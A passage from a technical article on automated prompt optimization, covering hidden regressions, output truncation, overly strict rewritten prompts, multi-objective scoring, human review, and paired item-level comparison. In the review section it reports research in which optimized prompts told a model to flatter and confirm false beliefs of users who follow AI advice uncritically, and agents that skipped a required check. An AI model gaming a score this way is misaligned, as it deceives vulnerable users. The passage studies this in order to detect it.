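| Format | A single JSON object (structured text that software can read) and nothing else | An output that parses as JSON in full, with exactly the right keys |
| Citation (HotpotQA only) | Titles of the paragraphs that support the answer | Titles that all appear in the input, with at least one if the question is answerable |
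| Abstention | "UNANSWERABLE" if the context lacks the information | That word as the answer to an unanswerable question |
| Length | An answer of at most 20 words | A count of 20 words or fewer |

The rule for extracting JSON also mattered a great deal. The code scored everything except format on the first JSON object it found in the output. If it found none, the item scored zero on exact match and counted as a violation of every other requirement that applied.

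The task model was Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, and the proposer model was Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each optimizer had 100 training and 150 validation items and could call the task model at most 500 times. The output cap was 200 tokens for question answering and 1,024 for IFEval. Han and Kim ran every combination of optimizer and task three times, for 27 runs, then repeated all 27 with a gate inside the search, for a total of 54.

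They then compared each optimized prompt with the initial one, item by item. A new violation is a test item that met a requirement before optimization and broke it afterwards, and a repair is the opposite. Net regression is new violations minus repairs, as a share of all test items. When they ran the initial prompt twice to measure noise, no requirement had new violations on more than 0.7% of items.

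The HotpotQA results seemed to strongly support erosion. Exact match rose from 19.3% to 53.6% with GEPA, 51.7% with TextGrad and 40.6% with MIPROv2. Net regression in citations was 22.3 points with GEPA (about 100 of the 450 test items), 10.7 with TextGrad and 41.6 with MIPROv2. Abstention and answer length also got worse with all three optimizers. By the criterion set in advance, every optimizer had caused regressions.

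The other two tasks provided little supporting evidence. On SQuAD 2.0, exact match rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%, yet violations of the abstention rule fell by 2.0 to 5.7 points and answer length hardly changed. On IFEval, the initial prompt already scored 90.8%, and no optimizer changed the average by more than a point.

Han and Kim had also guessed that regressions would come from prompts in which the optimizer had deleted a requirement. But the requirement's key phrase remained in 61 of 63 cases, and 27 of those 61 still showed a regression. The check covered only the key phrase, so it could have missed wording elsewhere that weakened the requirement.

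### The missing answers

Violations of the citation, abstention and length rules rose and fell together across the HotpotQA runs, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim checked the stored outputs and found that 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations (98.4%) were outputs without any JSON object. Nearly all of the new violations therefore occurred because the model never reached the citations, not because it cited worse.

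The optimized prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, although they still told it to output only JSON. Responses were capped at 200 tokens, so many ended in the middle of the reasoning. All 1,629 question-answering outputs without a readable answer, across every condition of the study, were exactly 200 tokens long. The experiment didn't record why each response stopped, but the cap almost certainly cut these off.

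Among items where both prompts produced a readable answer, net regression was within three points of zero on citations, abstention and length. These items may be easier questions that need less reasoning, so this comparison alone could mislead. A second run of the same prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens avoids this problem. The table shows net regression in points on HotpotQA under the two caps, where negative figures are improvements.

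| Measure | Output cap | Initial | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (%) | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| No readable answer (%) | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Net regression, citation | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Net regression, abstention | 200 | – | 18.9 | 22.4 | 10.4 |
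| | 1,024 | – | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Net regression, length | 200 | – | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
| | 1,024 | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

With the larger cap, every response was complete, the regressions disappeared and exact match rose further. MIPROv2 went from the weakest optimizer to the strongest, so the choice of optimizer also depended on a setting outside the prompt.

The 200-token cap had also applied during the search, and truncated responses scored zero there too, so the metric did penalize truncation. The optimizers kept the prompts that elicited reasoning because those prompts gained more on questions whose responses fit under the cap than they lost on the rest. Two prompts can have the same average score even if one is slightly wrong on every item and the other is much better on most items but returns nothing on the rest.

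One stated requirement, that the output contain only a JSON object, conflicted with accuracy. Even with the larger cap, 25.7% to 62.2% of the optimized outputs began with reasoning, compared with 2.7% under the initial prompt. The initial prompt also broke the format rule on more than 90% of items, but mostly by adding code-block markers around the object, which are easy to strip. A program that accepts only JSON would fail on either the markers or the reasoning, while a more lenient one would still find the answer. The optimized prompts also made responses longer and therefore more expensive. The 90th-percentile length was 85 tokens under the initial prompt and between 235 and 355 under the optimized prompts.

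A team might resolve the conflict by adding a reasoning field before the answer in the JSON object, so that the model could work through the question without breaking the format. Han and Kim didn't test this, and the output cap would still have to be large enough to fit both the reasoning and the answer.

### Two simple gates

The study also tried two ways of protecting the unscored requirements. One was a selection gate, applied after the search. It retested the three best candidates from each run on the 150 validation items plus 50 unanswerable questions, and passed only those with no net regression on any requirement. If none passed, it kept the initial prompt.

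On HotpotQA, this gate rejected all 21 optimized candidates, which eliminated the entire gain in accuracy. The rejections were defensible under the 200-token cap because the prompts left many users without an answer. But the cause can't be determined from a rejection alone, and a larger cap would have made the same prompts safe on these measures. On SQuAD 2.0, where the prompts had no such fault, the gate still returned the initial prompt in four of nine runs. Average exact match was between 49.7% and 61.2% with the gate, compared with 72.0% to 78.0% without it.

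A rule of zero regression is too strict for a set of this size. In three HotpotQA runs, the initial prompt itself was among the candidates, and it failed the comparison with its own earlier results by one or two items. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, even at temperature 0. Suppose that on 200 items, chance produces an average of one new violation and one repair per requirement, which is within the noise that Han and Kim measured. If *V* is the number of new violations and *R* the number of repairs, and each follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events), the unchanged prompt fails with probability

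$$P(V>R)=\frac{1-P(V=R)}{2}\approx\frac{1-0.31}{2}\approx 35\%.$$

With three requirements and independent errors, a candidate prompt fails at least one requirement 72% of the time. Real errors overlap, which lowers this figure, but a gate must still allow for noise. A team can estimate how much to allow by running the incumbent prompt twice.

During the search, the in-loop gate gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement and gave the optimizer a description of the violation. The table shows the results for HotpotQA with the 200-token cap, as percentages.

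| Measure | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, no gate | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Exact match, in-loop gate | 47.4 | 18.6 | 37.7 |
| No readable answer, no gate | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| No readable answer, in-loop gate | 19.0 | 0.6 | 10.1 |
| Strictly valid JSON, no gate | 19.2 | 32.7 | 63.6 |
| Strictly valid JSON, in-loop gate | 73.7 | 9.5 | 78.4 |

GEPA and TextGrad produced prompts whose outputs followed the format far more often, but exact match fell by 6 and 14 points. These prompts remained less accurate than the ungated ones when Han and Kim raised the cap to 1,024 tokens, so truncation doesn't explain the whole loss. Both gates were meant to halve new violations while losing no more than one point of accuracy, but neither did so on either question-answering task.

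MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its gated question-answering runs. That prompt almost always broke the format rule, so under the gate it scored about 5% on HotpotQA and zero on SQuAD 2.0. GEPA and TextGrad made progress from the same prompt, even though such low scores give a search few successes to build on. MIPROv2's proposer model also received the same descriptions of violations as they did. Han and Kim did not find out why MIPROv2 stalled.

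### How far the result reaches

The study gives good evidence that a count of broken requirements can hide a single upstream failure, but weaker evidence that optimizers leave unscored requirements intact. HotpotQA supplied nearly all the regressions, one model produced all the answers, and a planned replication with an open model did not take place. Models may well differ in how often they reason before giving a structured answer. The analysis of missing answers and the second run with a larger cap were done after the main results, without significance tests.

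Each search explored between one and ten distinct prompts, far fewer than in the optimizers' original papers. A longer search would come closer to the theorem's premise of complete optimization and might find trade-offs that these runs missed. The study also had only three runs per combination, so it could have missed moderate effects. Han and Kim estimate that, under plausible assumptions, it could reliably detect only net regressions of about 15 points or more.

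The checks were coarse. A citation passed if its title appeared anywhere in the input, even if the cited paragraph had nothing to do with the answer. The checks did not cover requirements that companies often care about, such as a polite tone or not promising a refund. These requirements are harder to check with code, and compliance with them is the most likely to decline unnoticed.

### When the scoring code misreads an output

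In the HotpotQA runs, the code tolerated a change of format and so hid it. Two cases from Wahi show that the code around a metric can also select the wrong prompt.

An early prototype optimized a judge's prompt, which told a model to rate software from 1 to 5. The proposer model replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the scoring code filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Human ratings tended to be near 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimizer selected the prompt with the placeholder as the best candidate, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

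In the other case, an edit asked for a list of findings instead of the single JSON object the earlier prompt had requested. The model returned a list with correct classifications, but the scoring script crashed on it. Depending on how the surrounding code handled the crash, the run stopped or the candidate scored zero.

Wahi proposes applying each edit provisionally and having code verify that the prompt still parses and still declares the same output format. This check would stop both edits, but it probably would not have stopped the HotpotQA prompts, which still declared the right format even though the model didn't follow it. A team therefore also has to check real outputs with the product's own parser and output cap. Han and Kim recommend reporting the rate of truncated and unreadable responses next to the target score.

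### Prompts that tighten the rules

An optimizer can also satisfy every scored requirement by writing a prompt that is stricter than the task. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) calls this prompt hacking. One task asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's rewritten prompt demanded exactly 65. Other rewrites lowered a limit of 300 words to 200 or banned words that the task allowed. The paper's instructions to the judge include an example in which a newspaper ad had to stay under 200 words and use "unfortunately" three to five times. The rewritten prompt set a limit of 150 words and required the word exactly three times.

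Language models count badly, so a prompt that aims well inside the limit passes the check more often. A small safety margin may be sensible, but the metric records only whether the limit held, so a prompt scores no worse for setting a large margin or leaving the writer no freedom.

Singhal and colleagues propose an optimizer called PrefPO, in which one language model compares the outputs of two prompts and another rewrites the losing prompt. A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, also asks for as few changes as possible. They compared PrefPO with TextGrad on 148 instruction-following tasks that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. In the table, a prompt succeeds only if all 20 of its responses meet every criterion.

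| Prompts | Success rate (%) | Flagged as hacking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | – | 12.8 |
| TextGrad | 84.5 | 86 |
| PrefPO | 82.4 | 37 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 75.7 | 31 |

The flags came from GPT-4.1, which compared each prompt with the task's criteria and looked for extra restrictions on structure or format. It judged each prompt three times, and the majority verdict stood. The three votes usually agreed, but GPT-4.1 could have repeated the same mistake, and no person checked the flags. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts, including one that merely asked for a response in English, which wasn't among the criteria. The difference between TextGrad and PrefPO is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are doubtful.

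Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions make responses worse in ways the metric misses, though the flags describe the prompts, not the responses. The setting also differs from most production use, because each of the 148 prompts served a single task and an optimizer could tailor its restrictions to that task's criteria. The comparison did not include GEPA and MIPROv2 because they look for one prompt to use on every input. A ticket company could still have the same problem if its metric penalizes replies over 150 words. The optimizer might write a prompt that requires exactly three sentences, even for customers whose problems take ten steps to fix.

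### Scoring several requirements at once

The obvious response to an incomplete metric is to add what it lacks. The simplest method is a weighted average of *n* separate scores:

$$\mu_{\text{total}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mu_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1.$$

The weights determine how large a loss on one requirement the optimizer will accept for a gain on another. Suppose the ticket company gives a weight of 0.8 to the right label and 0.2 to a valid format. A candidate that gains five points on labels and loses fifteen on format changes the total by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = +1 point. The optimizer accepts it, and an additional 15% of tickets arrive in a form that the company's software can't read.

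Multiplying the scores prevents such trades. If each requirement counts as 1 when met and 0 when broken, a single violation makes an output's combined score zero. The in-loop gate worked this way, and its results show that when the seed prompt almost always fails one requirement, nearly every output scores zero and the scores barely separate better candidates from worse ones. Fixing the code-block markers by hand first, or accepting them, would have helped in that study.

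In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) tested a harder version of the problem, in which one prompt must do several jobs well. They used TextGrad to optimize a judge prompt that rates news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and those of human experts, averaged over the four criteria. The seed instruction was only to rate from 1 to 5. They compared ten configurations, which differed in how much of the process handled the criteria together and in whether a validation check could reject a rewrite. They ran each configuration three times with Qwen3 models.

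In six of the ten configurations, no optimized prompt beat the seed. All six were among the eight that optimized one prompt for all four criteria, and the other two of those eight gained about 0.01. The best configuration optimized a separate prompt for each criterion, with the validation check, and raised the correlation from 0.274 to 0.305.

Darshan and Divekar identify two causes. When one model call had to give feedback on all four criteria, the feedback became vague. Another language model rated how closely the feedback focused on a single criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Good instructions also interfered with each other. When Darshan and Divekar combined the best separately optimized instruction for each criterion in one prompt, the correlation was 0.220, below even the seed's 0.284. They suspect this was because the instructions differed so much in length.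 The fluency instruction had about 800 tokens, while the relevance instruction had only four tokens.

The result depends on the models. In a repeat of the experiment with the stronger DeepSeek v4 models, every configuration improved on its seed. Separate optimization again gained the most, rising from 0.287 to 0.403, but the joint prompts started higher and finished between 0.409 and 0.429. A team that cares about its judge's final quality would have preferred a joint prompt here, which also needs one model call instead of four. The feedback was still vague when one call covered all the criteria, so vagueness alone doesn't prevent improvement.

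All of this evidence comes from one dataset and one kind of optimizer. Meeting four overlapping standards of quality is also a different problem from giving one correct answer in valid JSON. Code can check the JSON, and the JSON rule is less likely to crowd out other instructions because it takes only one line.

A team can also leave the scores separate and choose between candidates after the search. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a production recommender system that builds written profiles of its users. Its developers wrote seven versions of the prompt and had judges score factuality, coherence and specificity. The longest version won on factuality and coherence, while a shorter one won on specificity. The developers also used MIPROv2 and BootstrapFewShot, but only to propose candidates. They decided what to deploy using a wider evaluation, which included how useful the profiles were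 to the recommender.

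## What human review of an optimized prompt can catch

When a metric leaves out a requirement, someone who reads the optimized prompt may still notice a problem. Reading it seems an obvious precaution, since the prompt is plain text and shapes every reply, but there is also a serious argument that a team should not bother.

### The compiler argument

Programmers almost never read the machine code their compiler produces. They review the source, test the program and trust the compiler. By analogy, a team that compiles a prompt should review what people wrote (the task declaration, the examples and the metric) and leave the optimizer's wording alone. DSPy's developers argued along these lines in an early README, comparing prompts, as they usually do, to the weights of a neural network. *Prompt Engineering Wants to Become Compilation* likewise compares the work to machine-learning engineering,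 but adds that developers still need examples, metrics and judgment.

If a reviewer corrects the finished prompt by hand, the correction is lost the next time the team runs the optimizer, but a correction to the data or the metric carries over. Wahi reports an incident in which corrupted labels led an optimizer to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. A reviewer could have put the rules back, but until someone fixed the labels, they could have led the optimizer to remove the rules again on every new run.

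The weak point is the trust in the compiler. Let *s* be a source program, ⟦*s*⟧(*x*) the output that its author is entitled to expect for input *x*, and *C*(*s*) the compiled version. A correct compiler guarantees

$$C(s)(x)=[\![s]\!](x)\quad\text{for every input } x.$$

A prompt optimizer that starts from the seed π₀ and returns π̂ guarantees at most

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,m)\in V}\mu(\Phi(x;\hat\pi),m)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,m)\in V}\mu(\Phi(x;\pi_0),m).$$

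The optimizer's guarantee covers only one average score over the validation items *V*, unlike the compiler's, which covers everything the program is supposed to do on every input. Optimization can therefore change any behavior the metric doesn't measure.

A team could therefore skip reading the prompt if its metric covered everything the team cared about. Few metrics do, and writing one is hard. In 2024 the software developer Simon Willison called an article's instruction to "just" develop a scoring metric "possibly the biggest abuse of the term 'just' I have ever seen".

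The comparison with neural networks fits better, because training also preserves only what the score measures. But anyone can read a prompt, whereas people leave a network's weights unread because they can't understand them. Whether a prompt is worth reading depends on how much effort it takes and which faults reviewers find.

### How readable the prompts are

Singhal and colleagues measured readability as well as prompt hacking on their 148 instruction-following tasks. GPT-4.1 scored each prompt out of six, with up to two points each for readability, asking for the right level of detail, and being easy to maintain. People rated the prompts for ten of the tasks on the same scale.

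| Prompts | Average length relative to the original | GPT-4.1's rating (148 tasks) | Human rating (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5.50 | – |
| TextGrad | 14.7 | 2.76 | 2.60 |
| PrefPO | 4.7 | 5.16 | 3.53 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 2.2 | 5.26 | – |

The lengths are averages over all the prompts each optimizer wrote, including those it didn't select. They vary widely, with a standard deviation of 10.75 for TextGrad's ratio. The original prompts were often a sentence or two, so a prompt 15 times as long may still fit on a page or two.

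In one task, the model had to write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop and end it with a set phrase. TextGrad's prompt for this task is 4,002 characters long. It bans apostrophes, contractions and accented letters, and tells the model to check the code number of the last character. PrefPO's prompt for the same task is 350 characters long, and both prompts passed the test every time. A human reviewer would soon notice that the task didn't call for a ban on apostrophes.

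Repetition makes a prompt harder to maintain. In another example from Singhal and colleagues, a prompt for a blog post states one length limit four ways: under 300 words, at most 299 words, a hard cap of 280, and a target of 240 to 270. If the posts come out too long, whoever maintains the prompt has to work out which number to change. On a separate set of reasoning tasks, 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive. Much of that probably comes from the demonstrations, which repeat the same field labels. Demonstrations are easier to skim than one rule in four versions.

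In the small human study, sixteen researchers and engineers at Distyl AI, the company that developed PrefPO, each rated three or four prompts without knowing which optimizer had written them. They agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's α of only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. PrefPO's lead over TextGrad is plausible, since GPT-4.1 ranked the two the same way, but its size is uncertain. The raters judged only how clear and maintainable a prompt seemed, and nobody planted faults for them to find. The study therefore shows that some optimized prompts are tiring to read, but it didn't test whether reviewers miss faults in them.

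A large product's prompt is long enough to be hard to review even without an optimizer. Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026), in *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, used GEPA to shorten the instructions of a DoorDash agent that answers merchants' questions. The system prompt, the ten sets of skill instructions and the tool descriptions came to 36,336 tokens, or roughly 27,000 words, which would take nearly two hours to read. The optimized versions were 3.5% to 7.6% shorter. GEPA could edit every part in each round, so a reviewer couldn't assume that it had only deleted a few passages.

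### What a reader can find

The best evidence that reading an optimized prompt helps comes from Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They ran GEPA on three tasks whose scores deliberately rewarded bad behaviour. In one task, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and notes on each user showed whether they tended to follow AI advice uncritically. The score rewarded the model for agreeing with those who did.

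One optimized prompt stated the resulting strategy so openly that a reviewer would hardly need test results to reject it. The model was to treat a user's suspicion as a delusion or a mistake if the notes showed that the user consulted professionals or checked facts, and to confirm that the suspicion was true if the user acted on advice "without review".

Across the three tasks, most of the prompts that often led a model to exploit the score also described how to do it. Biddulph and Carroll compared these prompts with models that had learned to exploit the score through reinforcement learning. At similar rates of exploitation, the strategy appeared less consistently in those models' written reasoning than in the prompts. When a language model deleted the offending passages from the optimized prompts, exploitation fell and performance on the real task generally improved.

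Reviewers can also learn why a prompt scores well by reading it. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents could use a query channel to get information before making a decision. The saved GEPA prompts for two of the models contained rules for predicting the right decision from visible features of the task, so these agents could succeed without the query. A company that expected its agent to check before acting would want to know this, even if the agent's decisions were correct.

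A reviewer finds deletions more easily by comparing the new prompt with the old one. During the DoorDash search, one candidate's only change was to delete a rule about store IDs that the team had marked as fixed. The rule told the agent when to supply a store's ID, when to leave it out, and never to use a business's ID instead. A check on scores rejected that candidate, but a later one inherited the deletion and passed because none of the examples sampled in that round depended on the rule.

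The team also had a language model check that the text of each rule was still present. The candidate passed because a duplicate of the rule appeared elsewhere in the instructions. But the agent receives the instructions for a skill only while that skill is active. If the duplicate belonged to another skill, the agent could answer a sales question without receiving the rule. A comparison of the two versions would have shown the missing paragraph as a block of deleted lines.

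Some faults are obvious only to a reader who knows the subject. The false rule that Melcer and colleagues traced, which discouraged answering "unknown" to puzzles, seems sensible unless the reader knows that some of the puzzles have no definite answer. For the ticket company's severity rules, a support engineer would be a better reviewer than the developer who ran the optimizer.

Biddulph and Carroll knew what to look for because they had built the flaws into the scores. A company's reviewer doesn't have that advantage. The sycophantic prompt would alarm anyone, but when a metric seems reasonable and has a flaw that nobody suspects, the optimizer may write instructions that also seem reasonable.

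### What the text does not show

In several of Biddulph and Carroll's prompts, deleting the main description of a strategy left harmless-looking fragments that still encouraged it indirectly, and exploitation fell but did not stop. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that a careful person might notice the odd fragments, but they did not test this.

A prompt may also not mention a fault that the task model already had. In one task, the model built chains of words and then criticized its own work, and it scored better if it didn't mention weak links. In an early version, the model often skipped the criticism even before optimization. The optimizer didn't need to write an instruction to skip it, so a reviewer would have found nothing in the prompt.

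Compliance with a requirement can also fall while its key phrase remains in the prompt, as often happened in Han and Kim's study. A reader could have noticed that the prompts encouraged reasoning, but not that the reasoning would exceed the output cap and cut off the answer.

Other changes show up in neither the prompt's text nor its score. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that some prompts changed which evidence a model selected for a claim without improving its final verdict. With a new prompt, a model that labels support tickets could assign the same labels as before but base them on the customer's tone instead of the reported fault. A reviewer would discover this only by examining the model's explanations, which can be unreliable.

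Wahi treats approving an edit and approving its results as separate decisions. In a production system he describes, code can reject an edit that a language-model reviewer has approved, and tests on the edited prompt can reveal a regression that the reviewer missed. The same division makes sense for human reviewers, who can judge whether a rule is acceptable but can't predict how often the model will follow it.

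### Dropbox's relevance judge

Engineers at Dropbox optimized a judge for Dash, the company's search product. They found several faults in the text of their prompts and changed the optimization process to prevent them. The judge reads a query and a document and rates the document's relevance from 1 to 5. Its ratings affect search ranking, training data and internal evaluations. Human annotators had rated a set of query–document pairs on the same scale and written a short explanation for each rating.

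The first judge used OpenAI's o3, which rated pairs well but cost too much to run on all of them. In March 2026, Dropbox described moving the judge to gpt-oss-120b, a much cheaper open model. The prompt that engineers had tuned for o3 performed worse on the new model, so they ran GEPA on it. For each disagreement with a human rating, the proposer model received the size and direction of the error, the annotator's explanation and the judge's reasoning.

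In early runs, the optimizer copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the documents into its prompts, which raised scores on the training examples but not on others. Some candidates also changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. Anyone who knew the task would see this mistake at once, but software would probably not detect it, because every rating on the shorter scales is also valid on the original one. Such a prompt could also score quite well without ever giving a 4 or 5 if most documents in the development set had low human ratings.

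The engineers responded by adding a reminder to every piece of feedback. In it, they instructed the proposer model not to copy examples or keywords, not to change the basic terms of the task, such as the rating range, and to look for general rules. This is a good use of reading and answers part of the compiler argument, because the engineers changed the instructions for the search instead of just correcting one prompt by hand, so the correction also applied to later runs.

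The reminder is only a request to a language model, but a short program could enforce most of it by searching each candidate for usernames and long phrases from the development set and checking that the 1–5 scale is still there.

The metric was normalized mean squared error, the average squared gap between the judge's rating and the human rating, scaled from 0 (perfect agreement) to 100. On gpt-oss-120b, the error was 8.83 with the original prompt and 4.86 with the optimized one. If 100 represents a four-point miss on every document, the typical error fell from about 1.2 rating points to 0.9. Adapting the judge to a new model took one or two days instead of one or two weeks.

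Dropbox reported these figures itself and does not describe a test set that the optimizer never saw. The comparison also somewhat favours the optimizer, because the original prompt was tuned for o3. Part of the gain may come from adapting the prompt to gpt-oss-120b, which engineers could also have done by hand, though more slowly.

The engineers then tried gemma-3-12b, a much smaller model that often returned malformed JSON. With the original prompt, 358 of 856 responses were unreadable. MIPROv2 reduced this to 9, and the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26. Dropbox treats an unreadable response as completely wrong. If that means an error of 100, unreadable responses contributed about 41.8 points to the error before optimization and 1.1 after. The average error among readable responses would then have risen from about 8.7 to 16.4.

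That calculation depends on how Dropbox scored unreadable responses, and the two groups of readable responses cover different documents. The optimized prompt may have produced readable ratings for harder cases. Either way, the overall error fell mostly because formatting improved, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the ratings themselves improved. No one could have learned this by reading the prompt. Dropbox eventually judged gemma-3-12b too weak for its most demanding uses.

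### Choosing from approved lines

Dropbox also wanted to improve the o3 judge that was already in service. Several systems depended on it, and the engineers considered a complete rewrite too risky, so they restricted what the optimizer could do.

When the judge's rating differed substantially from a human's, people wrote a short explanation of what the judge got wrong. The team condensed these explanations into single-line instructions and collected them in a library. One instruction is to rate documents more than a year old at least one point lower unless they are clearly evergreen. The optimizer could only choose which instructions to add to the existing prompt and how to combine them.

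Review is much easier when the optimizer can only choose lines from a fixed library. If the library has 30 lines, people can read all 30 once and then let the optimizer try any combination. Each line comes from a human explanation, so a reviewer can find out why it exists. The optimizer can't copy a username into the prompt or change the rating scale unless a person has put that into the library. If the new prompt causes a problem, engineers can remove the added lines one at a time and rerun the tests.

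The combinations still need testing. Thirty lines allow about a billion selections, and two sensible lines can interact badly. Suppose a second line lowered the rating of unfinished drafts by one point. An old draft would then lose two points, which neither line's author may have intended. When Darshan and Divekar combined four good instructions in a judge prompt, it did worse than its seed. With so many possible selections, the optimizer is also more likely to find one that scores well by luck.

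The main drawback is that the optimizer can't discover a rule that nobody has written down. It chooses from a fixed list, as MIPROv2 does, and people have to keep adding to the list. GEPA could have found a pattern across many disagreements that no single annotator had noticed. Dropbox reports a substantial cumulative improvement from this method, but shows it only in a chart. It does not compare the method with an unrestricted search on o3, so the value of what the restriction ruled out is unknown.

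PrefPO-Minimal, which requests minimal changes, gives a rough idea of how much a looser restriction lowers performance. Its final success rate was about seven points below that of ordinary PrefPO, although the confidence intervals overlap. It also improved more slowly, reaching 65% after five rounds, when PrefPO had reached 78%. But relative to the originals, its prompts were less than half as long as PrefPO's.

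A limit on the number of edits is weaker protection than a library of approved lines. As Wahi points out, one edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a different prompt. A reviewer who sees only the latest change might approve each step without noticing how much the prompt has changed overall. Comparing each candidate with the last version a person read in full avoids this.

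### Deciding how closely to read

Reading a prompt line by line is most valuable when a bad instruction could do serious harm and the metric is unlikely to detect it. Prompts for systems that answer customers directly often meet both conditions, because metrics rarely cover tone, promises or unfair treatment. So do prompts for agents that can issue refunds or change accounts, and health chatbot prompts, which clinicians may need to approve or reject. An optimized instruction of 300 or 400 words takes a few minutes to read, which is little time compared with the optimizer's search.

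Free rewriting suits prompts that have little established behaviour to protect and whose outputs can be checked with code or against human labels. Dropbox allowed it when moving its judge to cheaper models. A person should still skim the winning prompt for copied text and altered definitions, and a program can search for both. If the prompt is too convoluted to skim, the team can ask the optimizer for a shorter version or delete passages that don't affect the score.

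Restricted edits make more sense when the current prompt already works well and other systems depend on it. They also suit prompts as long as DoorDash's, which nobody will read in full for every release. A team can lock the rules that must not change, use code to check that their wording and position are unchanged, and have people read only the parts the optimizer was allowed to edit.

The ticket company might use all three approaches. It could let the optimizer rewrite the prompt that labels severity, since engineers' labels provide a good check. A support engineer would then read the rules once. For a prompt that drafts replies to customers, its staff would read every line. Once that prompt had worked well for several months, the company could limit the optimizer to adding approved lines.

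## Comparing an optimized prompt with the one in service

Reading a prompt doesn't show how often the task model will follow it, so the ticket company also has to run the optimized prompt and the one in service on the same labelled tickets and compare the results. A one-line edit by an engineer will probably leave most answers the same, but an optimizer may replace the whole text, which could change the answer to any ticket, including kinds that have worked for months. The average score doesn't show how many answers changed.

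### Repaired and newly broken items

An item is repaired if the incumbent got it wrong and the candidate gets it right. It is newly broken if the opposite happens. With *R* repaired and *G* newly broken items,

$$\text{net change}=R-G,\qquad \text{churn}=R+G.$$

The average score reflects only the net change. Suppose that, on 500 test tickets, the candidate prompt gets 30 right that the current prompt got wrong, and 20 wrong that the current prompt got right. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but 50 outcomes have changed. A candidate that corrected ten tickets and introduced no new errors would gain the same two points.

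McNemar's test, the standard test for pass/fail results on matched items, uses only the items that changed. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies it to prompt variants tried on the same coding problems. If the two prompts were equally good, each changed item would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$z=\frac{R-G}{\sqrt{R+G}}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{50}}\approx 1.41.$$

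The usual threshold is 1.96. Two equally good prompts with this much churn would differ by ten tickets or more, in either direction, about 16% of the time. The candidate with ten repairs and no breaks has the same net gain, but if the prompts were equally good, all ten changes would go the same way only about 0.2% of the time, so only this candidate's gain is convincing.

The first candidate, with a *z* of 1.41, may still be better than the prompt in service. The 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from about −0.8 to +4.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gain with this much churn, the company would need about 2,000 tickets.

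The team would need even more tickets if it compared the two averages as though they came from separate sets of tickets. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference would then be 2.5 points instead of 1.4. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated the required sample size both ways for 40 pairs of models. The paired test needed fewer items, by a median factor of 2.15. To use it, a team only needs to save the result for each item.

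### The item-level study

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (October 2026), Chinmoy Mitra and Tarek Mahmud counted the items that optimized prompts repaired and broke. GPT-5 was the proposer model, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini were the task models. The optimizer rewrote a five-part prompt up to three times, each time starting from the latest version even if its score had fallen. From the second round on, the proposer also received a list of the items its previous edit had repaired or broken. Most runs returned the version with the best validation accuracy, and some returned the final version.

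The table compares each returned prompt with its seed on test items withheld from the optimizer. The Hearsay task is to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. The MMLU items are exam questions in six subjects, and each subject has its own prompt.

| Task (test items) | Task model | Accuracy change (points) | Repaired | Newly broken | Churn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2025 (30) | GPT-4.1 Mini | −3.3 | 3 | 4 | 23 |
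| PUPA (38) | GPT-4o-mini | +10.5 | 7 | 3 | 26 |
| PUPA (38) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +26.3 | 10 | 0 | 26 |
| IFBench (42) | GPT-4o-mini | +4.8 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| IFBench (42) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.8 | 12 | 2 | 33 |
| Hearsay (49) | GPT-4o-mini | −2.0 | 8 | 9 | 35 |
| Hearsay (49) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +2.0 | 7 | 6 | 27 |
| MMLU (393) | GPT-4o-mini | +2.0 | 31 | 23 | 14 |
| MMLU (393) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +2.3 | 17 | 8 | 6 |

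Across all nine rows, the optimized prompts repaired 101 items and broke 59. On Hearsay with GPT-4o-mini, the number of correct answers fell by only one, but 17 outcomes changed. The optimized prompt repaired eight items and broke nine of the 35 that were correct with the seed prompt.

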